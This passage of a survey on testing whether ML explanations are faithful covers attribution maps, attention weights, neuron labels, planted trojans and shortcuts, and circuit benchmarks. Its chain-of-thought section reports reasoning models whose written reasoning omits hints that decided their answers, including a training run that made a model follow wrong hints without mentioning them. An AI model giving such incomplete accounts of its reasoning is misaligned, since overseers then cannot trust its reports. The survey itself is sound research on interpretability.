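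Consistency is encouraging because it was associated with recovery of the true features on artificial data, but a method could also be consistent by making the same mistake every time. ConSDL scored about the same on sparse probing as less consistent autoencoders, so the benefit of its extra consistency is not yet clear. ConSDL also requires more computation, and nobody has tested it on models with billions of parameters.

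Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain why autoencoders might learn different features even if a model has one true set. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder too small for all the features will learn roughly the most common ones, and a larger one will learn those and more. Their analogy is a person with a very limited vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient than a single word for the pair. The single word would save space, but describing a tree alone would then require a second word meaning "without the sidewalk".

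The theory predicts that features in small autoencoders should reappear in larger ones. In two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, about 70 percent of the features found by autoencoders with 4,096 latents had matches in autoencoders of every larger size tested, up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. The overlap was at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation.

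This agrees with the finding that autoencoders recover common features first, but it doesn't fully explain the failures on artificial data. The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had a latent for every feature, so under the theory they should have recovered nearly all the features. But the theory's proof assumes that the autoencoder comes close to the best possible loss and that the directions are distinct enough, and one or both assumptions may have failed there. The features that persist could also reflect the text more than the model, because the same common words appear in the data for any two autoencoders. Repeating the comparison on a randomly initialized embedding model would help distinguish these explanations.

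## Agreement with human judgement

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model. Many published scores instead compare it with a person's answer, such as the outline of the object in a photograph, the words an annotator highlighted in a review, or a reader's idea of what a set of sentences has in common. These scores measure plausibility, and are evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the model relies on the same things as the person.

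### Maps that fall on the object

Samek and colleagues warned in 2015 that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask, which marks every pixel of an object. A mask of a handwritten 3 would miss the blank paper that helps distinguish it from an 8. A classifier may also use an object's surroundings, or statistics of the whole image that have no particular location. In their experience, heatmaps look more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate, but nothing guarantees that a heatmap will match human intuition.

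Many researchers scored maps by location anyway. In the Pointing Game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies within 15 pixels of an object of the right class. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. On PASCAL VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, pointing at the centre of every picture scores 69.5 percent, while the best method in the paper reached 85.1 percent. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one object of another class, the figures were 42.6 and 72.3 percent.

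On one of the three networks tested, gradient maps scored 78.6 percent. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 percent, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image. Yet it had easily beaten gradients in the deletion tests of Samek and colleagues. The networks and images differ, so the comparison is rough, but the two kinds of test clearly don't have to agree.

*Excitation Backprop* lists as a failure a map that highlighted the faucet instead of the sink. Sinks and faucets usually appear together, so the network may have learned to recognize sinks by their faucets. If it did, the map was correct even though the Pointing Game counted it as a miss. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that scoring maps this way assumes the model relies only on what is inside the box around the object. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022)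 suggests that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background.

A map that highlights the object can also mislead. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the confirmation bias of people who see such a map and conclude that the network used the object. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that an edge detector can score well even though it ignores the network. It also reports an experiment with a simple linear classifier. An imperceptible change to the classifier left its accuracy the same but gave the top left corner of the picture the highest attribution. The Pointing Game score fell from 100 percent to 0, although the corner did contribute most in the altered classifier.

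A stricter version of the test joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, the score for photograph $x_i$ is its share of the total:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A map that spreads evenly over the grid of four photographs scores 0.25. This test no longer penalizes a map for highlighting the background of the right photograph. But Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, where the features of one dog influence the score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both may be faithful. So they altered the network to give each photograph its own output, which the other three cannot affect, and any attribution to those three is then certainly wrong.

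Researchers still report localization as a main result in 2026. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that its new attribution method localizes better than all the others it tested on a vision transformer. A localization score is more informative about the model when paired with a test of what the classifier uses, as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends. If the highlighted regions miss the object but the classifier uses them, it has probably found an effective but unexpected way to recognize the class.

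### Words that people highlight

Human rationales play the same role for text as boxes do for images. A common score is the number of words that both the attribution and the annotator selected, divided by the number that either selected. If each selects four words and two are the same, the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

Basu and Chakraborty compared this overlap with their win rate, the percentage of random word sets that an explanation beats. They tested attention and gradient explanations on entailment problems, using about 400 examples for each of three models (GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral). They detected no correlation, and all six values were below 0.04 in absolute value. They had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 with samples of this size, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that overlap accounts for only 2 percent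 of the variance in win rates.

The correlations are across examples for one explanation method at a time, so they don't show whether methods that agree better with people are more faithful overall. GPT-2 also solved only 31 to 34 percent of the entailment problems in the paper's experiments with different prompts, which is about chance for three possible labels. At that accuracy, there is little reason to expect GPT-2 to use the words that justify the right answer.

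In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) compared attributions with human expectations that depended on the model's prediction. For example, the verb after "the consultant that loves the parents" should be singular. If the model predicted a singular verb, they expected a singular noun ("consultant") to receive the highest attribution, and if it wrongly predicted a plural verb, they expected a plural noun ("parents") to. They built similar tests for pronoun gender.

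They also measured two kinds of consistency as a stand-in for faithfulness. In the first check, they replaced nouns with others of the same gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and correlated the attributions before and after. In the second, they compared the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The table gives results for artificial sentences about pronouns. Its consistency figures are correlations from the first check, for cases where the model predicted a feminine pronoun.

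| Network | Plausibility, gradients | Plausibility, SmoothGrad | Consistency, gradients | Consistency, SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| QRNN | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, made the attributions of all three networks much more plausible. It also made attributions far less consistent for the QRNN, a type of recurrent network. For the LSTM, another recurrent network, consistency rose in the cases shown, except when the model predicted a masculine pronoun, where it fell from 0.45 to 0.40.

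Consistency is an imperfect stand-in for faithfulness, however, because an attribution that always highlighted the third word would be perfectly consistent whether or not the model relied on that word. The comparison with a smaller model also assumes that models with similar behaviour use similar reasoning, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg listed but did not endorse. So the study is good evidence that a more plausible attribution can be less stable, but weaker evidence about faithfulness.

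### The dispute over attention weights

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The recurrent network turned each word into a vector $h_t$ that also contained information about the surrounding words. The attention layer computed weights $\alpha_t$ that added up to 1, and the classifier based its answer on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. A heatmap of these weights looks like an explanation, and researchers often presented it as one.

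Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. On long film reviews, the rank correlation of attention weights averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the low correlation came partly from the first network mixing information between words, since a high weight on the vector for "film" may reflect the words around it.

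They then held the vectors fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. Exceptions included hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few telling words were hard to replace.

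In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights did not come from any actual model. Jain and Wallace had picked the weights separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the part of the network that normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one possible.

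Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Giving every word the same weight hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so changing the weights there could not reveal much. They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it learned the task (F1 score, where 1 is perfect):

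| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The imitation with different attention | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On a fourth dataset, about types of anemia, the imitation's weights did as well as the original ones.

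Jain and Wallace's search shows that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so a heatmap can't establish that only the highlighted words could have produced the answer. The search doesn't show that the original weights misdescribe the original model, which did use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network shows that trained attention tends to pick out words that are informative about the label. But because this is a different network from the original model, weights can score well by reflecting the data rather than the model, which is also a weakness of ROAR.

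Attention weights correlate only weakly with the effect of leaving words out. This is probably the best evidence against treating the weights as faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of Jain and Wallace's paper convincing. It isn't conclusive, since leaving out one of two redundant words understates their importance, and Jain and Wallace caution that neither of the measures they compared with attention is a ground truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Neither paper affects earlier work that used attention only to give people plausible rationales.

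### Labels for neurons and latents

People also rely on their own judgement when they name a neuron or a latent after the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's last layer, using sentences from four datasets. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from novels, characters were taking objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of pockets and bags.

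Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

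Bolukbasi and colleagues partly attribute this to the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset can be about something quite different from those in another. Superposition could also contribute, but it would not by itself explain why random directions look just as meaningful.

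The annotators rarely disagreed about whether a neuron had a pattern, and the patterns were real. But a pattern in the top ten sentences of one dataset does not establish what the neuron means. The same is true of sparse autoencoder latents, whose labels also often come from top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a label on several datasets. A random direction is also a useful control, because a neuron's label gives little information if it looks no better than the random direction's label.

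### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Language models can also write their own explanations. In a "chain of thought", a model works through a problem in text before answering, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The text usually reads like a person's working, so its plausibility is poor evidence that it is faithful. But because the model's earlier words become part of its input, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as in a deletion test.

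Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to intermediate steps and paraphrased the text. Other researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Each result has at least one innocent explanation:

| Change | Result that casts doubt on the reasoning | Another possible explanation |
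| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer stays the same | The missing steps only checked the answer |
| Insert an error | The answer stays the same | The model noticed and corrected the error |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer changes | The paraphrase lost a detail |
| Add a hint to the question | The answer follows the hint, but the text doesn't mention it | The model would have given that answer anyway |

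Recent experiments try to make these changes more natural and precise. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instructs a language model to write a next step that is wrong but plausible and matches the style of the earlier steps. For paraphrases, it instructs the model to keep all the information and the order of the steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and removes all the later ones, which could still contain the correct result. It repeats this at different steps to find where the reasoning influences the answer most. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors, lets the model continue, and finds that the influence of the written steps depends on the difficulty of the task.

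Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the reasoning and asked for a new answer. Their score combines necessity $N$, a measure of how much removing a fifth of the steps affects the answer, with sufficiency $S$, a measure of how well a fifth of the steps preserves it:

$$\text{score} = N \times (1 - S)$$

On 50 school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.12, which gives a score of 0.75. The choice of unit mattered here too, since DeepSeek-R1-7B had a necessity of 0.80 when the test removed whole steps but 0.13 when it removed individual tokens.

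Basu and Chakraborty also tested three unnamed frontier models on 500 examples per task. On arithmetic, one model scored 0.86 and answered 93 percent of the problems correctly, while another scored 0.01 and answered 95 percent correctly. They call the second model's reasoning "decorative". That may go too far, because a low score shows only that the model can answer without most of the written steps. A student who could do a sum mentally may still have used the working on the page, and that working may accurately record the mental calculation.

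Hints test more directly whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out. If a hint changes a model's answer on 40 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint on 8 of them, the model acknowledges the hint 20 percent of the time. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged hints in less than 20 percent of cases. *Lie to Me* describes a more favourable comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user.

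*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how training can produce such omissions. A model learned arithmetic from problems that came with hints, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Because 75 percent of the hints were correct, the model could reach about 75 percent accuracy by copying them. With ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training each made it mention hints much more often. One of them also made it considerably more accurate on problems with wrong hints, so it had partly stopped relying on the hints as well as mentioning them more.

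Reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the steps it does contain are not necessarily false. The omission still matters to anyone reading the reasoning to find out why the model gave an answer, because the hint may have decided that answer.

### When agreement is the right measure

Sometimes human judgement is the correct standard. When Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects, the boxes were the intended result, so comparing them with hand-drawn boxes was a fair test. A label for a neuron also has to make sense to its readers, however accurate it is. If an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, researchers should test it with people.

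Overlap with a human annotation may be the wrong thing to measure. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared three localization scores, including the Pointing Game, with how accurately people classified images with the help of heatmaps. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 on one dataset and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other comparisons, so a heatmap that closely matches the object's location is not much more likely to help its user. This analysis covered only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. A test of usefulness should also include the classifier's mistakes, because users need to catch them.

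## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers usually have no right answer to check an explanation against, but they can create one by planting a cause of a model's behaviour. They confirm that the model uses it, then see whether an explanation method finds it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this informally when they trained their wolf classifier on photographs with snow. Later researchers used the idea to score many methods at once, first on images and text and then on models' internal components.

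### Planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network still named the animal paired with that background 97 percent of the time.

They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The first version marks the whole background evenly and leaves the animal blank. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done best in the ROAR experiments, scored 0.06 and 0.08. The second version replaces the even marking with the method's own map of the same background without an animal. Every method then scored at least 0.78,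 and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98.

So VarGrad came first under one answer key and second to last under the other. The first key probably penalizes it for picking out particular parts of the sky, which the network may well rely on more than others. The second key mostly measures whether adding an animal changes the map of the background, and an edge detector might do fairly well on that. Neither key is certain to be right. The 97 percent shows that the background is enough for the network to decide, but the network may also use the animal when there is one. Photographs of birds in bamboo would have helped settle this.

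Researchers can also use a planted cue to check other tests of faithfulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes a test that rated a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients above the plain one. On a model with a planted cue, the smoothed version also matched the cue better. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of methods.

Attribution maps were less helpful with another planted defect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images, then compared each method's map of a mislabeled image with its map of the same image from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Both maps could be correct, because a network that has learned to label a particular dog as a bird may still use the dog to recognize the picture.

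### Trojans and the blank map

A trojan is a hidden rule trained into a network that makes a particular trigger in the input produce a particular wrong answer. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50. Four used small pictures as triggers, such as a smiley-face emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog" when it appeared anywhere in a photograph. These triggers worked on at least 85 percent of the images they were meant for, and the network's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

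Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing these triggers. They scored each method by the average difference per pixel between its map and the right answer, a map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods did better than an edge detector most of the time, but nearly all did worse than a blank map, which is zero everywhere. Only occlusion, the old method of covering one patch at a time, often did better than the blank map.

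This result is less damning than it sounds, because a blank map is wrong only where the trigger is. The triggers measured 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, or about 8 percent of the picture, so a blank map's average error is about 0.082. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a faint value of 0.1 everywhere else would have an error of about 0.092. It would lose to the blank map, even though anyone looking at it would spot the trigger at once. But as Casper and colleagues point out, a map could also beat the blank one by highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else.

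A later version of the paper replaces the difference with a correlation, which ignores any constant value added across the map, so the faint map in the example would get a perfect score. Occlusion was still the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including plain gradients and LIME, beat it on average, but only slightly. The first measure alone therefore does not explain why most methods did poorly.

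### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did the same for text classifiers. They added two new tokens to the vocabulary, which we can call A and B, and enlarged each training set by 20 percent with texts in which these tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: A means a negative label and B a positive one.
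- Token in context: A and B have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the second and third kinds, they also put one special token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token's presence alone did not predict the label.

Their checks were stricter than those for the planted backgrounds. On new texts with the shortcut, the models were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models without the extra training data scored 50 percent, which is chance. Results were very similar on texts in which the shortcut contradicts the original label, so that a model has to override the rest of the review.

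The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The table shows precision for an LSTM and BERT on short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
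| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

(Integrated gradients start here from an unknown-word token for the LSTM and from a mask token for BERT.)

For BERT, the length of the gradient was best or within 0.01 of the best for every type of shortcut on all three datasets. For the LSTM, the best method depended on the type of shortcut. Integrated gradients were best at finding a token in context in these reviews, and gradient times input was best for ordered pairs. A method that scored perfectly on the single token could still do poorly on harder shortcuts. On long film reviews, gradient times input scored 1.00 on the single token but 0.35 on the token in context.

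Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient has one value for each coordinate of a token's embedding, and these values have to be combined into one score. With BERT and a single token in short reviews, using the gradient's length gave a precision of 0.99, while averaging its values gave about 0.42, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. This gap is surely too large to be noise, though smaller differences may be, since each figure comes from a single training run.

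### Transformers with a known program

To test explanations of internal computation, researchers need a transformer whose mechanism they know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, produces one without training by translating a short program in a language called RASP into weights that carry it out. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One feed-forward block writes a 1 wherever the character is "x" and a 0 elsewhere. An attention head in the next layer averages those numbers by attending equally to every position up to and including the current one. For the text "axxb", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2.

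Each variable of the program has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so we can say exactly what each component does. But Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit still depends on the ablation used.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench (2024) by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Each training step runs the network on one input, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a second input, and adjusts the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the one the intended algorithm gives after the same swap. Swapping a component that has no role in the algorithm should leave the answer unchanged. The trained network has ordinary-looking weights, but researchers know which components carry out which steps of the algorithm. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic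 Interpretability?* (2026) presents a test built on InterpBench for AI agents that explain circuits.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench models to test the usual faithfulness score. They corrupted each known circuit by replacing some of its parts with the same number of parts from outside the circuit. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the better score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

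With resample ablation, a corrupted circuit scored better than the known circuit in at most 9.3 percent of comparisons. In those cases, the corrupted circuit was actually worse by at most a third of a percentage point on average. With zero ablation, corrupted circuits scored better in 71.7 percent of comparisons on one task, though they agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did.

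Resampling had an advantage here because the measure of agreement also used it, and zero ablation arguably tests the circuit on a different task. Still, anyone using zero ablation to find this model's mechanism would often have rejected the real one in favour of a damaged copy. Resampling was less reliable when both circuits were imperfect, as is usual in practice. On four tasks with pretrained models, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of comparisons, depending on which search method had produced the circuits.

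### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) compares methods on four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four ordinary models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B) and a fifth in the style of InterpBench. Only the fifth has a circuit known to be correct, and that circuit is for indirect object identification.

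The first track is about finding circuits. A method ranks the model's edges, and the test keeps the top 0.1 percent, then 0.2 percent, and so on in ten steps up to the whole model. With $m$ for the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ for the full model, $\mathcal{C}_k$ for the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated, the scores are

$$f(\mathcal{C}_k) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\bigr|\,dk$$

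This applies the AOPC's area-under-a-curve idea to edges instead of pixels. CPR, the performance ratio, is higher when the circuits do the task better. CMD, the distance from the model, is lower when their performance is closer to the model's. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 for the larger half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

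Scoring a range of sizes lets researchers avoid choosing an arbitrary cutoff, but it gives most of the weight to large circuits. Circuits with up to a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the area, even though they are the only ones small enough to explain much. A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.75, the same as if the circuit recovered nothing until it contained half the model.

The best methods on average were fast approximations of patching. Patching every edge takes one run of the model per edge. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with its value $a'$ on another prompt from a single gradient:

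$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The winning version averages gradients over five steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients do. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was 0.03 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in Qwen. Exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

The model with the known circuit gave a different ranking. The score in that test is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

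| Method | Distance from the model, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, five steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, five steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was the best of these in GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Too few examples would normally push a score toward 0.5, so its 0.28 suggests a more systematic problem. Mean ablation did much worse than the winner in GPT-2 but slightly better on the known circuit. The known-circuit result comes from only one small model, and the random ranking's 0.44 shows that chance alone can move the score by several hundredths. But the disagreement between the two tests is a reason not to assume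 that a low CMD means the method has found the right edges.

### Latents, neurons and supervised directions

The second track is about finding where a model stores a particular variable. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 but swaps in the supposed carry variable from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis and the location are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

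| What the test swaps | A city's continent, Gemma 2 | Position of the right answer in science questions, Gemma 2 | The carried one, Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 75 | 76 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 64 | 37 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 64 | 54 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 43 | 35 |

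The autoencoders' latents were generally no better than single coordinates of the activation, which *MIB* counts as neurons. This is disappointing for autoencoders, since one would expect a coordinate of the residual stream to mean very little. But the selection procedure can pick many coordinates at once, and a large set may contain most of a direction. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors may also contain part of the variable.

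DAS did best, but it is the only method here that learns its directions from examples of the variable. It also optimizes the quantity that the test measures, and earlier experiments showed that it can find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Its lead shows that the variables are easier to control along learned directions than through single neurons, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes them. No method did well on the carried 1 in addition, possibly because these models add in some other way.

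Methods have improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on *MIB*. Combining several rankings of edges gave a CPR of 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for exact patching, the best earlier method on this task, and 1.85 for the earlier method that had won overall. A value above 1 means that the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the model does, so the higher score shows better performance, not closer resemblance to the model. Another entry, which kept only edges whose effects had a consistent sign, did well on CMD. No method won overall, and no entrant reported a score on the model with the known circuit.

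In the second track, non-linear versions of DAS raised the continent score for Llama 3.1 from 75 to 84. Sutter and colleagues had shown that non-linear maps may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Arad and colleagues give the same warning and ask for more controls.

Two papers from early 2026 continue the trend. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the model, had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. *From Directions to Regions* describes activations by the region they fall in and the directions within it, instead of using one set of directions for all activations. Among methods that learn without labels for the variables, this one consistently did best on multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. The weak results for autoencoder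 latents are therefore probably due more to that method than to a general limit on learning without labels.

### Are planted mechanisms too easy?

Many researchers doubt that results on planted mechanisms carry over to learned ones. The bamboo forest always predicts the label, the special tokens in the film reviews never occur in normal text, and a compiled transformer has no superposition. Casper and colleagues concede that implanting a trojan tends to link trigger and response strongly, which may make it much easier to find than a real bug. The LSTM's scores fell when the test used two special tokens instead of one, so success on the easiest case may not carry over to harder ones.

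A method that misses an obvious cause is unlikely to find a subtle one, so failing a test with a known answer should count for more than passing it. That is a good reason to run such tests first and discard the methods that fail. A failure isn't conclusive, though, because artificial models have peculiarities of their own. When exact patching does well in GPT-2 and badly on a model trained to contain a circuit, either result could be misleading.

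Designers can also make the planted mechanism less tidy. InterpBench models have trained weights, Bastings and colleagues scattered special tokens through ordinary texts, and Liu and Chen added pathways to pretrained language models. None of these tests reproduces a mechanism spread over hundreds of components that all do other jobs as well. For such a mechanism, however, the alternative is a faithfulness score with no known answer to check it against, and Geng and colleagues showed that these scores can be higher for the wrong circuit even in small models. It seems best to treat passing one planted test as a minimum requirement, and passing several that differ in difficulty as stronger evidence for a method.

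### Tests by practical use

Researchers can also test an explanation without knowing the right one, by checking whether it helps someone with a task such as predicting a model's behavior, editing the model or debugging it.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. With integrated gradients, the sound model and the one that relied on backgrounds both had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted unexpected places, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the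 model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without any maps.

The researchers in that study also knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that it is harder to discover a false cue that nobody suspects. Casper and colleagues tested something close to this. They used nine methods that generate pictures of whatever triggers a given answer, without needing an image that contains the trigger. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and people averaged no more than 50 percent with any single method.

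There is also only modest evidence that explanations help people predict what a model will do. An earlier study that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand an image classifier better but were of limited help in predicting its output on new images.

Editing part of a model tests whether that part can control the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the part normally does so, because edits to a fact can work even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues helped to explain this known result.

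Success at a practical task is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if an unfaithful one would have failed. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmaps, which signal only whether the model is right, would pass a test of whether they help people decide when to trust the model, but they would be useless for predicting what happens when the input changes. A heatmap that attributes the answer "bird" to the sky implies that the model will often also answer "bird" for a dog pasted onto the same sky. If such predictions keep proving correct on inputs not used to produce the explanation, it must be at least roughly right about what the model responds to, although it could still be wrong about the steps between input and output.
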